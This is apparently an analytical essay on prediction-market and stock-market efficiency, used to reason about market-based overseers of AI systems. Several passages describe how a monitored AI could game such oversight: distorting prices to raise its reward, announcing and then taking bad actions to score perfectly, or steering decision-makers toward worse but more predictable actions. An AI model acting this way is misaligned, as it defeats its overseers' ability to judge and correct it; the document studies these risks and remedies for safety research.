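Prices on the large exchanges are good forecasts overall, but they contain errors that anyone can look up. Bürgi and colleagues studied prices on Kalshi, a US exchange, from 2021 to April 2025. They collected 313,972 prices, counting both sides of each trade, from the last ten days of trading in 46,282 contracts. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached.

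They also found a favourite-longshot bias, a pattern familiar from horse racing, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The errors are much smaller as probabilities. Their regression implies that a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%. An overseer with similar errors, of about 1.5 percentage points, would overestimate the probability of rare events by nearly half.

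Heavier trading did not remove the bias, which appeared even among the fifth of contracts with the most money at stake. The bias was weaker in 2025 than in 2024. Traders who posted offers ("makers") had an average return of −9.64%, compared with −31.46% for those who accepted them ("takers"). Both averages are negative because they give a 3-cent contract as much weight as a 97-cent one.

On Polymarket, the direction of the favorite–longshot bias depends on how researchers average returns. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

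| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each event, such as an election with many candidates | +4.1% | positive |

The first figure is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on longshots, so counting each event once reverses the sign. The bias was robust for politics and cryptocurrency but absent for sports. An audit of an overseer's average error can likewise depend on what the auditor treats as one case.

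Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on both exchanges by topic and by time to the outcome. Le fitted the relation

logit(frequency) = a + s × logit(price),

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). If a is near zero, a slope s above 1 means that prices are too close to 0.5, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. On Kalshi, political contracts had a slope of 1.83 in the last week or so before the outcome, not counting the final two days. With that slope, and a set to zero, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. Weather contracts had slopes below 1 in the last two days. In another check, events priced at 0.75 happened about 89% of the time in politics but 69% of the time for weather.

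Someone who knows only the topic can therefore predict the direction of many errors. Multicalibration is designed to prevent this kind of failure. About half of the raw variation in Le's slopes is statistical noise, but the political pattern appears on Polymarket too. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other categories, which seems to conflict with Le's result, but the two studies measured different things. Le counted individual trades, included those made months ahead, and left out prices below 5 cents and above 95. In Bürgi and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90.

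Large trades did not make political prices more reliable, although models of informed trading suggest they would. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single political contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The evidence for this gap on Polymarket is weak.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, according to The Jerusalem Post. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, by one of the four researchers, reports that one day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets were right about 78% of the outcomes and analysts about 62%. If a few skilled traders supply most of the accuracy, it matters much more whether a monitored system can outguess those few than whether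 it can outguess the crowd.

### Attempts to move the price

A monitored system might forgo trading profits to distort a price, because that price could determine its reward. Experiments suggest that such manipulation is difficult in an active market and easier in one with little trading.

In a laboratory market, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some traders to push the price up. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market was as accurate as before. Colin Camerer (1998) placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them shortly before the race. The odds moved, but any response from other bettors had no lasting effect.

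Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate. A manipulator, like a noise trader, trades for reasons other than profit and so loses money on average, which gives others more to gain from becoming better informed. The argument holds only if somebody can find out the truth and has enough money to act on it.

Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) tested less favourable conditions by making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Few people would have an independent opinion about whether a particular piece of code contains a hidden flaw, so a market on that question would more closely resemble the markets that were easier to manipulate.

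### Traders who already know the answer

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, describes a Polymarket account that first bet on a strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The account made about $553,000. The price may have been a reasonable summary of public information, but someone who knew about the operation could see that it was far too low.

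Mitts and Ofir searched for similar trades in two years of Polymarket data. They scored each combination of an account and a market by the size of the bet, its timing, its profit, and how one-sided the account's trading was. The 210,718 combinations they flagged won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million more than expected. They used a permutation test to rule out chance, and think the total is too low because careful insiders keep their bets small. But profit was one of the criteria for flagging, so the high win rate partly results from the method. They also acknowledge that they cannot see what any trader knew, or whether a winning bet was a hedge against losses elsewhere.

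The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* examines bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket and 25% of the time in political markets. The gap is consistent with insiders betting in political markets, but it could also arise if the political bets were made at higher prices within that range.

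Comparing types of question makes informed traders easier to identify statistically. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They separated markets about one company or person from markets about broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index, on which nobody is likely to have decisive private information. Trades moved prices more in the markets about one company or person, and nearly all of this effect was permanent, as we would expect if the trades carried information.

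One of these markets asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought "no". The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents, and Bezos did not attend. Here the leak did improve the forecast, at the expense of traders who had bought "yes".

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, market makers recover their losses to informed traders by quoting a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Bartlett and O'Hara found that on Kalshi the gap is only slightly wider for single names, yet makers earn 1.91 cents per contract on them, compared with 0.82 cents on other contracts. Makers gain 16.34 cents on each of the 63.4% of single-name contracts they win and lose 23.13 cents on each of the rest. Their profit comes from takers who pay too much for "yes". This predictable error by uninformed traders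 therefore funds the market that informed traders use, and removing it could leave makers without the income that covers their losses.

One-sided trading also gave makers some warning in markets about single names with prices between 30 and 70 cents, where it predicted both the eventual outcome and the makers' losses. It did not predict either in the broad markets, where a run of purchases may only reflect the latest movement of a stock index.

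### Traders who decide the answer

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using inside information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he had helped to plan and carry out the operation. The indictment alleges that he bet about $33,034, always on "yes", and made $409,881.

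Someone can completely control the outcome of a smaller event. In October 2025, users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

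A trader who can decide the outcome can profit at any price. If "yes" costs 0.3, the trader buys it, makes the event happen and gains 0.7. If "yes" costs 0.7, the trader buys "no" for 0.3, prevents the event and again gains 0.7. By buying the cheaper side, the trader gains at least 0.5 per contract. Against Hanson's market maker with b = 100, the trader can always earn at least 69 for revealing a fact that the trader created. The only protection is that the trader may care more about the event than about the money.

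A monitored system that predicts its own behaviour is in the same position. If it is rewarded only for accurate predictions, it can earn the maximum reward by announcing any action, good or bad, and then taking it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) analyses how forecasts can do harm when they influence events. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. No prediction for them can be accurate, because any prediction above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. The prediction with the best score is exactly 70%, at which the hospital withholds the care and most of these patients die.

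The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with the care and one without. This creates a new problem, which Hudson illustrates with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker must choose between two actions, the first with a 0.5 probability of success and the second with a 0.25 probability. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster says the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The forecaster gains by steering the decision-maker towards the worse action because its outcome is easier to predict.

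Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the world more predictable then raises all their raw scores equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then identify the best action in every equilibrium. In experiments with a toy problem, training on this objective removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

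The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This is a reasonable idealisation for two copies of a medical model, but it seems much less suitable for questions about what a system will do next, because the system may know its own intentions better than any rival forecaster.

### AI forecasters against the market

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had caught up with the best human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had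 probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

These contests compare AI with people, and a market price can be more accurate than any single person. Comparing forecasts with prices does not directly test efficiency either, because a forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit from its errors. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared language models with market prices at different levels of certainty. The models did best relative to the market when the price was near 0.5, and worst when it was near 0 or 1. The sizes of the models' and the market's errors had a correlation of between 0.19 and 0.41, so models and markets often did badly on different questions. A model could therefore have an edge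 over the market, but the correlation alone does not establish that a model could identify when to disagree with the price.

Profits are better evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a startup whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or one about every two weeks. If every price had been fair, the chance of growing the money this much would have been at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the AI's betting strategy. Among millions of accounts, a few people might manage it by luck, but few companies build such forecasters, so luck is a less likely explanation for the startup's result. Another founder told Alexander that his firm had beaten the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

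Prices on these exchanges were therefore not efficient relative to the best AI forecasters in the first half of 2026. This finding is narrow because Kalshi and Polymarket have many small markets, where an AI that starts with $35 can earn a great deal from errors too small to interest a large fund. AI traders also correct the prices they profit from, so their edge should shrink as more of them compete.

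An overseer built on market prices therefore seems to need traders at least as capable as the system it monitors. Evan Hubinger's market-making proposal could supply them by training AI models to act as forecaster and trader. Capable traders could remove pricing errors that the system might predict from public evidence, but prices could not reflect a fact about the system's output that only the system knew.

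## Market anomalies: how much predictable error is found in prices

Stock markets offer the longest record of people searching for predictable errors in a public estimate. Since the 1970s, economists have published hundreds of patterns, called anomalies, in which some stocks seemed to earn higher returns than a standard model of risk explains. Other researchers have since rechecked most of them, so we have a fair idea of how much of this predictability was real, how long it lasted and who could have used it.

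### How economists find an anomaly

To look for an anomaly, an economist picks a characteristic that investors could have observed at the time, such as a stock's return over the past year. For each month in the historical data, the economist sorts all stocks by this characteristic and simulates buying the top fifth and selling short the bottom fifth, which means borrowing those shares and selling them. The sales pay for the purchases, and the portfolio earns the difference between the two groups' returns over the next month. The economist averages these monthly returns over several decades and divides the average by its standard error to get a t-statistic. Economists usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 as too large to be luck.

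The top fifth may simply be riskier, so the economist also fits the equation

R_t = α + β M_t + e_t,

where R_t is the portfolio's return in month t, M_t is the market's return above the interest rate, and e_t is noise. Suppose the portfolio earns 0.6% a month, the market earns 0.5% and β is 0.2. Exposure to the market then explains 0.1%, and the remaining 0.5% is the alpha. According to the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), investors earn a reward only for exposure to the market, so alpha should be zero. Because of the joint hypothesis problem, a positive alpha may mean that the price was wrong or that the model of risk was.

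The best-known anomaly is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep outperforming stocks that have fallen. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported in 1993 that trading on it earned 1.0% to 1.5% a month, according to Chen and Welch (2026) in *What Useful Alphas?*. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas studied another anomaly, the drift after earnings announcements, in 1989. A stock's price jumps when the company reports better earnings than expected, then tends to keep rising. After a bad report, it tends to keep falling. To measure this drift, economists sort stocks by the size of the surprise. More generally, price moves that come with news tend to continue, while moves without news tend to reverse, as Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) note in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*.

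If these patterns are errors, momentum contradicts Fama's weak form of efficiency, because momentum uses only past prices, and the drift contradicts the semi-strong form.

### What researchers found when they checked again

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies through 2013. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original study's sample, 0.40% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26% after publication. After allowing for differences between predictors, they estimate that returns were 26% lower than in the original sample between its end and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

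*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) retested 452 anomalies. Many of the original studies gave tiny companies the same weight as giant ones, although few investors can trade tiny companies in any quantity. When Hou and colleagues reduced the influence of tiny companies, 65% of the anomalies had t-statistics below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a threshold of 2.78, which allows for the number of patterns researchers had tried, 82% failed.

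*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) starts from the 35% that passed and shows how that figure changes with the method. The paper calls each long-short portfolio a factor.

| Cumulative change of method | Factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that were not significant in the original study | 61.3% |
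| Test the alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many factors | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian one | 82.4% |

The largest increase comes from testing alphas, which are returns beyond what the CAPM predicts, instead of raw returns. For example, a portfolio that buys low-risk stocks and sells high-risk ones may earn nothing, yet have a positive alpha because the CAPM predicts a loss. The Bayesian correction groups the factors into 13 themes, so that a good record for one measure of cheapness counts as evidence for similar measures. The figure was again 82.4% after data from 93 countries were added. Two of the three researchers also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use such strategies.

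Jensen and colleagues add that Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann, using the original data and methods, reproduced nearly 100% of the factors they tried. The original calculations were therefore mostly sound, and the dispute is about which stocks, years and returns should count.

Chen and Welch show how much this choice matters, using about 200 anomalies from Chen and Zimmermann's public dataset. The table gives the median anomaly's monthly return.

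| Period | All stocks | Largest stocks, making up 90% of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The last figure is about 1% a year before trading costs, which could easily be as large. Momentum strategies did no better, with a median of 0.05% a month in large stocks after 2005.

Chen and Welch also tested whether the best surviving anomalies were lucky. Each anomaly's t-statistic is a true signal plus random noise with a variance of 1. If no anomaly had a true signal, the t-statistics of 200 anomalies would still have a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it (0.09 out of 1.09) reflected real differences. They therefore kept 8% of each return, which reduced the best anomaly's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. This assumes that the typical anomaly earns nothing. If we instead adjust each return towards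 the average anomaly's, the best anomaly's return is 0.13% a month.

These results are compatible with Jensen and colleagues' high replication rate, because a factor that performed well only in early decades can still pass a test over a long sample. Chen and Welch accept that the anomalies were real and think traders have largely eliminated them in large stocks. They tested only the standard published versions, so traders using more elaborate combinations or private data might still make money.

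### Risk, error or data mining

An anomaly may be a reward for risk, an error in prices, or a chance pattern that researchers found by testing many. McLean and Pontiff point out that these explanations predict different results after the original sample ends.

| Explanation | After the sample ends | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | The return vanishes | No further change |
| Reward for risk | No change | No change |
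| Error in prices | No change until traders learn of it | The return shrinks as they trade on it |
| What happened, on average | 26% lower | 58% lower |

No single explanation accounts for the whole return on these anomalies. Data mining explains at most 26% of the original return, and probably less, because some traders likely learned of the patterns before publication. At least another 32% disappeared after publication, as we would expect if traders were correcting errors. The remaining 42% could be a reward for risk, or could come from errors too costly to correct.

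The timing of the decline also counts against data mining as the main explanation. New data played no part in the original selection, so an accidental pattern should fail as soon as the sample ends. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns fell gradually, by 50% over about ten years, and attributes 38 of those 50 percentage points to a real fall in expected returns. But *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the loss in a factor's risk-adjusted performance grows by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. This trend fits both faster trading by professionals and more data mining by researchers.

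Predictors found by deliberate data mining hold up surprisingly well in later data, about as well as those published by economists. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, built about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using theory and selected those with t-statistics above 2. After the sample ended, these ratios kept 51% of their original returns, while published predictors kept 53%. The search also found several themes that economists published only decades later.

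The best evidence that anomalies are rewards for risk is that a few factors can account for many of them. In an earlier version of their study, Hou and colleagues found 161 significant anomalies, and only 46 of these still had significant alphas under their own model of risk. But this does not prove that the model's factors are risks, because economists build such factors from the same kind of sorted portfolios as the anomalies. Momentum does carry an obvious risk, since it occasionally crashes. Chen and colleagues found that the original papers attributed only 18% of 199 published predictors to risk and 59% to error. The predictors attributed to risk lost at least as much of their return as the others, although a fair reward for risk should last.

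Traders' behavior is also evidence of error. McLean and Pontiff found that after a pattern was published, trading increased in the stocks concerned, as did short selling of those the pattern marked as overpriced. The returns that remained were higher in stocks that are costly or risky to trade. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, in a study cited by Jensen and colleagues, found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. This fits less well with the error explanation, since traders elsewhere can read the same journals.

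### Predictable only in hindsight

Returns can look predictable afterwards even if investors made the best possible use of everything they knew. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, prove this in a model that excludes both risk and error. Each of N companies has J characteristics, and its growth is

growth = X₁g₁ + X₂g₂ + … + X_J g_J + noise,

where X₁ to X_J are its characteristics and g₁ to g_J are the effects of each one. Investors know the characteristics but have to learn the effects from past data. They do not mind risk, they start with correct prior beliefs, and they update them by Bayes' rule.

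Suppose investors' best estimate is that a certain characteristic adds 2 percentage points to a company's growth, but it actually adds 3. Every company with this characteristic then does better than its price implied. An economist who later sorts stocks by it will find a genuine pattern. But investors could not have exploited that pattern at the time, because the evidence they had made an effect of 1 point just as likely as an effect of 3.

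With few characteristics and many companies, investors learn the effects accurately and such patterns are negligible. When the number of characteristics J is comparable to the number of companies N, the economist's test rejects efficiency almost every time. If the economist instead uses only data available at each date, the resulting portfolio earns zero on average. In the notation of relative efficiency, the first test's information set G includes facts that nobody had when the market set the price.

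Martin and Nagel then used each US stock's returns over the previous 120 months to predict its next return. Using five decades of data, they recovered momentum and several other well-known anomalies. When they estimated the patterns at each date from only the preceding 20 years, the predictions were much weaker, and in recent years they were nearly worthless.

Prices can also contain large errors that nobody is able to locate. In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) study traders who have to estimate each stock's alpha from past returns. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In US data from 1965 to 2020, the best strategies available to these traders had annual Sharpe ratios below 0.7. Someone who knew every stock's true alpha would have averaged a Sharpe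 ratio above 4.8.

A simple calculation shows how such a gap arises. Suppose 2,000 stocks are mispriced, half overpriced and half underpriced, and a correct bet on each has a Sharpe ratio of 0.11. If the bets are independent, a trader who knows which way each one is mispriced can combine them for a Sharpe ratio of 0.11 × √2000, or about 4.9. A trader who has to infer each direction from five years of returns will be right about 60% of the time, and betting equally on every stock will then give a Sharpe ratio of just under 1. According to Inquire Europe, Xiu compares the problem to picking real coins from among fakes, with "too many coins and not enough time".

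A small timing mistake can create an apparent anomaly. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date gave an average profit of 0.32% per trade in 2026. But 178 of the headlines appeared after the market closed, so for those the rule traded at prices from before the news. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. This is one short test of a one-day strategy in large stocks, so it does not show that the longer drift after earnings has disappeared.

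### How long an edge takes to show

A genuine edge may take decades to distinguish from luck. Suppose a strategy has an average annual return of μ above the interest rate, with standard deviation σ. After T independent years, the standard error of the average is σ/√T, so the expected t-statistic is

μ / (σ/√T) = S√T,

where S = μ/σ is the annual Sharpe ratio. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 therefore takes (2/S)² years. For S = 0.5, this is 16 years. That is also the highest Sharpe ratio that traders could achieve according to Chicago Booth's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?*, a summary of an earlier version of Da and colleagues' work.

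| Annual Sharpe ratio | Example | Years to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Median anomaly in large stocks after 2005 | about 330 |
| 0.26 | Median anomaly in all stocks after 2005 | 59 |
| 0.5 | Best achievable strategy, earlier estimate | 16 |
| 0.7 | Upper limit in Da and colleagues' later version | 8 |
| 4.8 | Perfect knowledge of every alpha | 0.17 (two months) |

Even these times are optimistic. After 16 years, the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only a 50% chance of a t-statistic above 2. It takes 36 years to raise the chance to 84%. If returns are normally distributed, the strategy earns less than the interest rate in about three years out of ten, so an investor may well abandon it before its t-statistic reaches 2. About 23 of every 1,000 traders with no skill will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck.

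### Professional investors

Most professional managers fail to beat the market in the long run, according to the Chinese news article *散户的外挂来了？* (凤凰网, 2026). Most people who trade individual stocks also underperform or lose money, according to *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). *Retail Trader's Ruin* (2026) tested two popular chart signals on 567 European stocks from 2005 to 2026, and neither beat simply holding the stocks.

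However, the average result is weak evidence of efficiency. All investors together own the whole market, so one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss, and the average investor must trail the market after costs even if prices are full of errors. A better test is whether more managers do well than luck would explain. In 2010, Fama and Kenneth French compared the actual spread of US mutual funds' returns with the spread that chance would produce if no manager had any skill. They concluded that few managers had enough skill to cover their funds' costs.

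The standard counterexample is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion Fund, which averaged nearly 40% a year after fees over more than three decades. Luck is not a plausible explanation. Even if the fund's annual returns had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, about twice the stock market's, its t-statistic would be above 5, and a fund without skill would have less than one chance in three million of doing so well. Renaissance has kept its methods secret, so other traders cannot copy them and thereby remove the errors the fund exploits.

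### AI traders

AI forecasters have made large profits on small prediction markets, but public tests on large stocks have so far found little sign of an edge. Wang ran six small and mid-sized language models through 91 simulated trading periods, covering a rising market, a falling market and a crash. No run had a significant alpha, and in the median run, exposure to the market and to common investing styles accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill.

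A model may also have memorized what happened in the period being simulated. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was indistinguishable from zero. Models can often identify a company even when its name is hidden. When Dehkordi and colleagues masked company names in news stories, commercial models picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%.

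Dehkordi and colleagues fixed their analysis before unsealing the 2026 returns. Their own model's predictions had a correlation of 0.065 with stocks' daily moves in the last validation quarter, but only 0.020 in the sealed test. The commercial models did better at reading news from before the market opened. Their readings had a correlation of about 0.075 with the price change from the previous close to the opening, but almost none with the change after the opening, because the opening price already reflected the news.

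More favourable results are hard to interpret. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), Jia, Yu and colleagues report that a simulated account gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund that tracks the US market gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models, and it had larger temporary losses than the fund. 李 reports in *AI基金经理更厉害？* that JPMorgan's best AI agent beat a standard mix of stocks and bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year in a 20-year simulation, but that the bank warned against treating this as proof of skill. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) describes a test by Tsinghua University researchers, covering a little over two years of Chinese trading, in which one model gained 85.3% and another lost 24.2%, while the index gained 36.9%. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that difference was skill. In Wang's tests,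 two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

Trading costs reduce the remaining gains. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a reproduction of one AI trading system whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents trading real money in cryptocurrency markets. 43.2% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, but about half of those closed at a loss.

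These tests do not settle whether the strongest AI systems can beat the stock market. Wang's models were much weaker than those systems, and a firm whose AI could beat the market would have good reason not to publish the result.

### Who can outguess a stock price

A price can be efficient relative to almost every investor and still contain errors that Medallion predicts. It can also become more or less efficient relative to a given investor without any new fact about the company. A trader who knew about momentum in 1980 had an edge that largely disappeared in the stocks of big companies once many others knew about it.

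This suggests that an audit of an overseer shows only the errors the auditors could find, and that small errors take many checks to detect. For example, if an overseer gives outputs a 50% chance of being good and only 48% are, an auditor needs about 2,500 outputs of known quality to expect a t-statistic of 2.

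## Limits to arbitrage: known errors that nobody can profit from

Most stock-market anomalies are small, and economists still argue about whether they are errors at all. Some other pricing errors have been large and obvious from simple multiplication, yet they lasted for months or even decades. Traders knew about them but either had no way to profit from them or were unwilling to take the risks required.

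### Palm and 3Com

In March 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A buyer of one 3Com share would therefore get about 1.525 Palm shares plus a stake in the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. A stake in a company cannot be worth less than zero, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

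Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, describe what happened instead. On Palm's first day of trading, its shares closed at $95.06 and 3Com's at $81.81. The implied value of the rest of 3Com was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −63.16

dollars a share, or about minus $22 billion in total. Newspapers pointed this out the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days. The joint hypothesis problem does not arise here, because nobody needs a model of risk to see that the two prices were inconsistent.

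In theory, a trader could easily profit by borrowing 1.525 Palm shares, selling them for $144.97, buying one 3Com share and keeping the $63.16 difference. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, the trader would return them to the lender and still own a stake in the rest of 3Com. The main risk was that 3Com would cancel the distribution, for example because the tax authorities refused to approve it.

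In practice, traders could not find enough Palm shares to borrow. 3Com still held 95% of them and had legal and tax reasons not to lend. Individual investors owned most of the rest, and they rarely lend shares. By mid-March, traders had sold short 19% of the publicly traded shares. The figure reached 45% a month later and 148% in July. It can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap shrank as short selling grew.

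Options gave traders another way to bet against Palm, but a much less profitable one. On March 17, a Palm share cost $55.25, but a trader who used options to mimic a short sale until November received only $39.12 a share, because option prices already reflected most of the error. Lamont and Thaler conclude that Palm's price was wrong even though it offered almost no exploitable arbitrage.

They found 18 deals of this kind between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them share prices implied a clearly negative value for the rest of the parent company. They concede that these companies were a tiny part of the market and that most large stocks are easy to borrow. But they argue that if the market got such simple cases wrong, it may well have mispriced internet stocks in general. This argument is only partly convincing, because Palm's price, though unusually easy to check, was also unusually hard to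 correct.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

Under a 1907 merger agreement, Royal Dutch and Shell pooled their cash flows, with 60% going to Royal Dutch and 40% to Shell, but kept separate shares. Royal Dutch should therefore have been worth exactly 1.5 times as much as Shell. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, report that the ratio was 30% too low in 1981 and more than 15% too high in 1996. Traders could easily borrow shares in either company to sell short.

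Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that the relative prices of such twins move with the markets where each trades most. When British stocks rose, for example, Shell tended to gain on Royal Dutch, although both shares were claims on the same business. They considered explanations including voting rights, exchange rates and the timing of dividends, but only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the facts, and even those left some unexplained.

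A trader who bought the cheaper share and sold the more expensive one had no fixed date by which the prices had to converge. To measure the risk, de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009) simulated this trade on 12 pairs of twin shares between 1980 and 2002 in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*. One version opened a position when the price gap exceeded 10% and closed it when the gap fell to 5%. After trading costs, it earned about 9% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain. But its returns had an annual standard deviation of 31%, compared with 22% for the US stock market, and one position stayed open for more than five years.

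Trading costs may also have limited arbitrage. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites an earlier study in which Leonard Rosenthal and Colin Young concluded that these costs would have eliminated the profits in the 1980s.

Two comparisons suggest that the missing end date mattered. When a company lists the same share in two countries, traders can convert one listing into the other, and the prices usually differ by less than 1%. When six of the 12 pairs announced that they would merge their shares, their prices moved sharply towards the correct ratio. Royal Dutch and Shell merged theirs in 2005.

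### Losing money while being right

J. Bradford De Long and three colleagues described "noise trader risk" in 1990, the danger that the people who pushed a price away from its true value will push it further before it recovers. A trader who bets on the recovery can run out of money before it happens.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with two contracts for the same German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. The trader is certain to gain 5,000 by the delivery date. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000. A trader who cannot pay has to close the position at a loss of 5,000.

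The price gap between twin companies can widen a lot before it narrows. In January 1980, the two Unilever shares were mispriced relative to each other by about 10%. The gap reached 39% in August 1981, then narrowed to 5% by May 1983. A trader who bet against it in January 1980 was right that it would narrow, but needed enough money to cover the losses over the first 19 months.

In the early 2000s, Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier added another reason for delay. In their models, traders discover an error one after another, and none of them knows how many others have noticed it. No single trader is large enough to correct the price, so it is corrected only when enough of them act. Suppose a stock is 10% overpriced and a short position costs 1% a month to maintain. A trader who sells it short today loses money if the others take more than ten months to join in. A trader may even profit by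 owning an overpriced stock for a while and selling just before the rest do.

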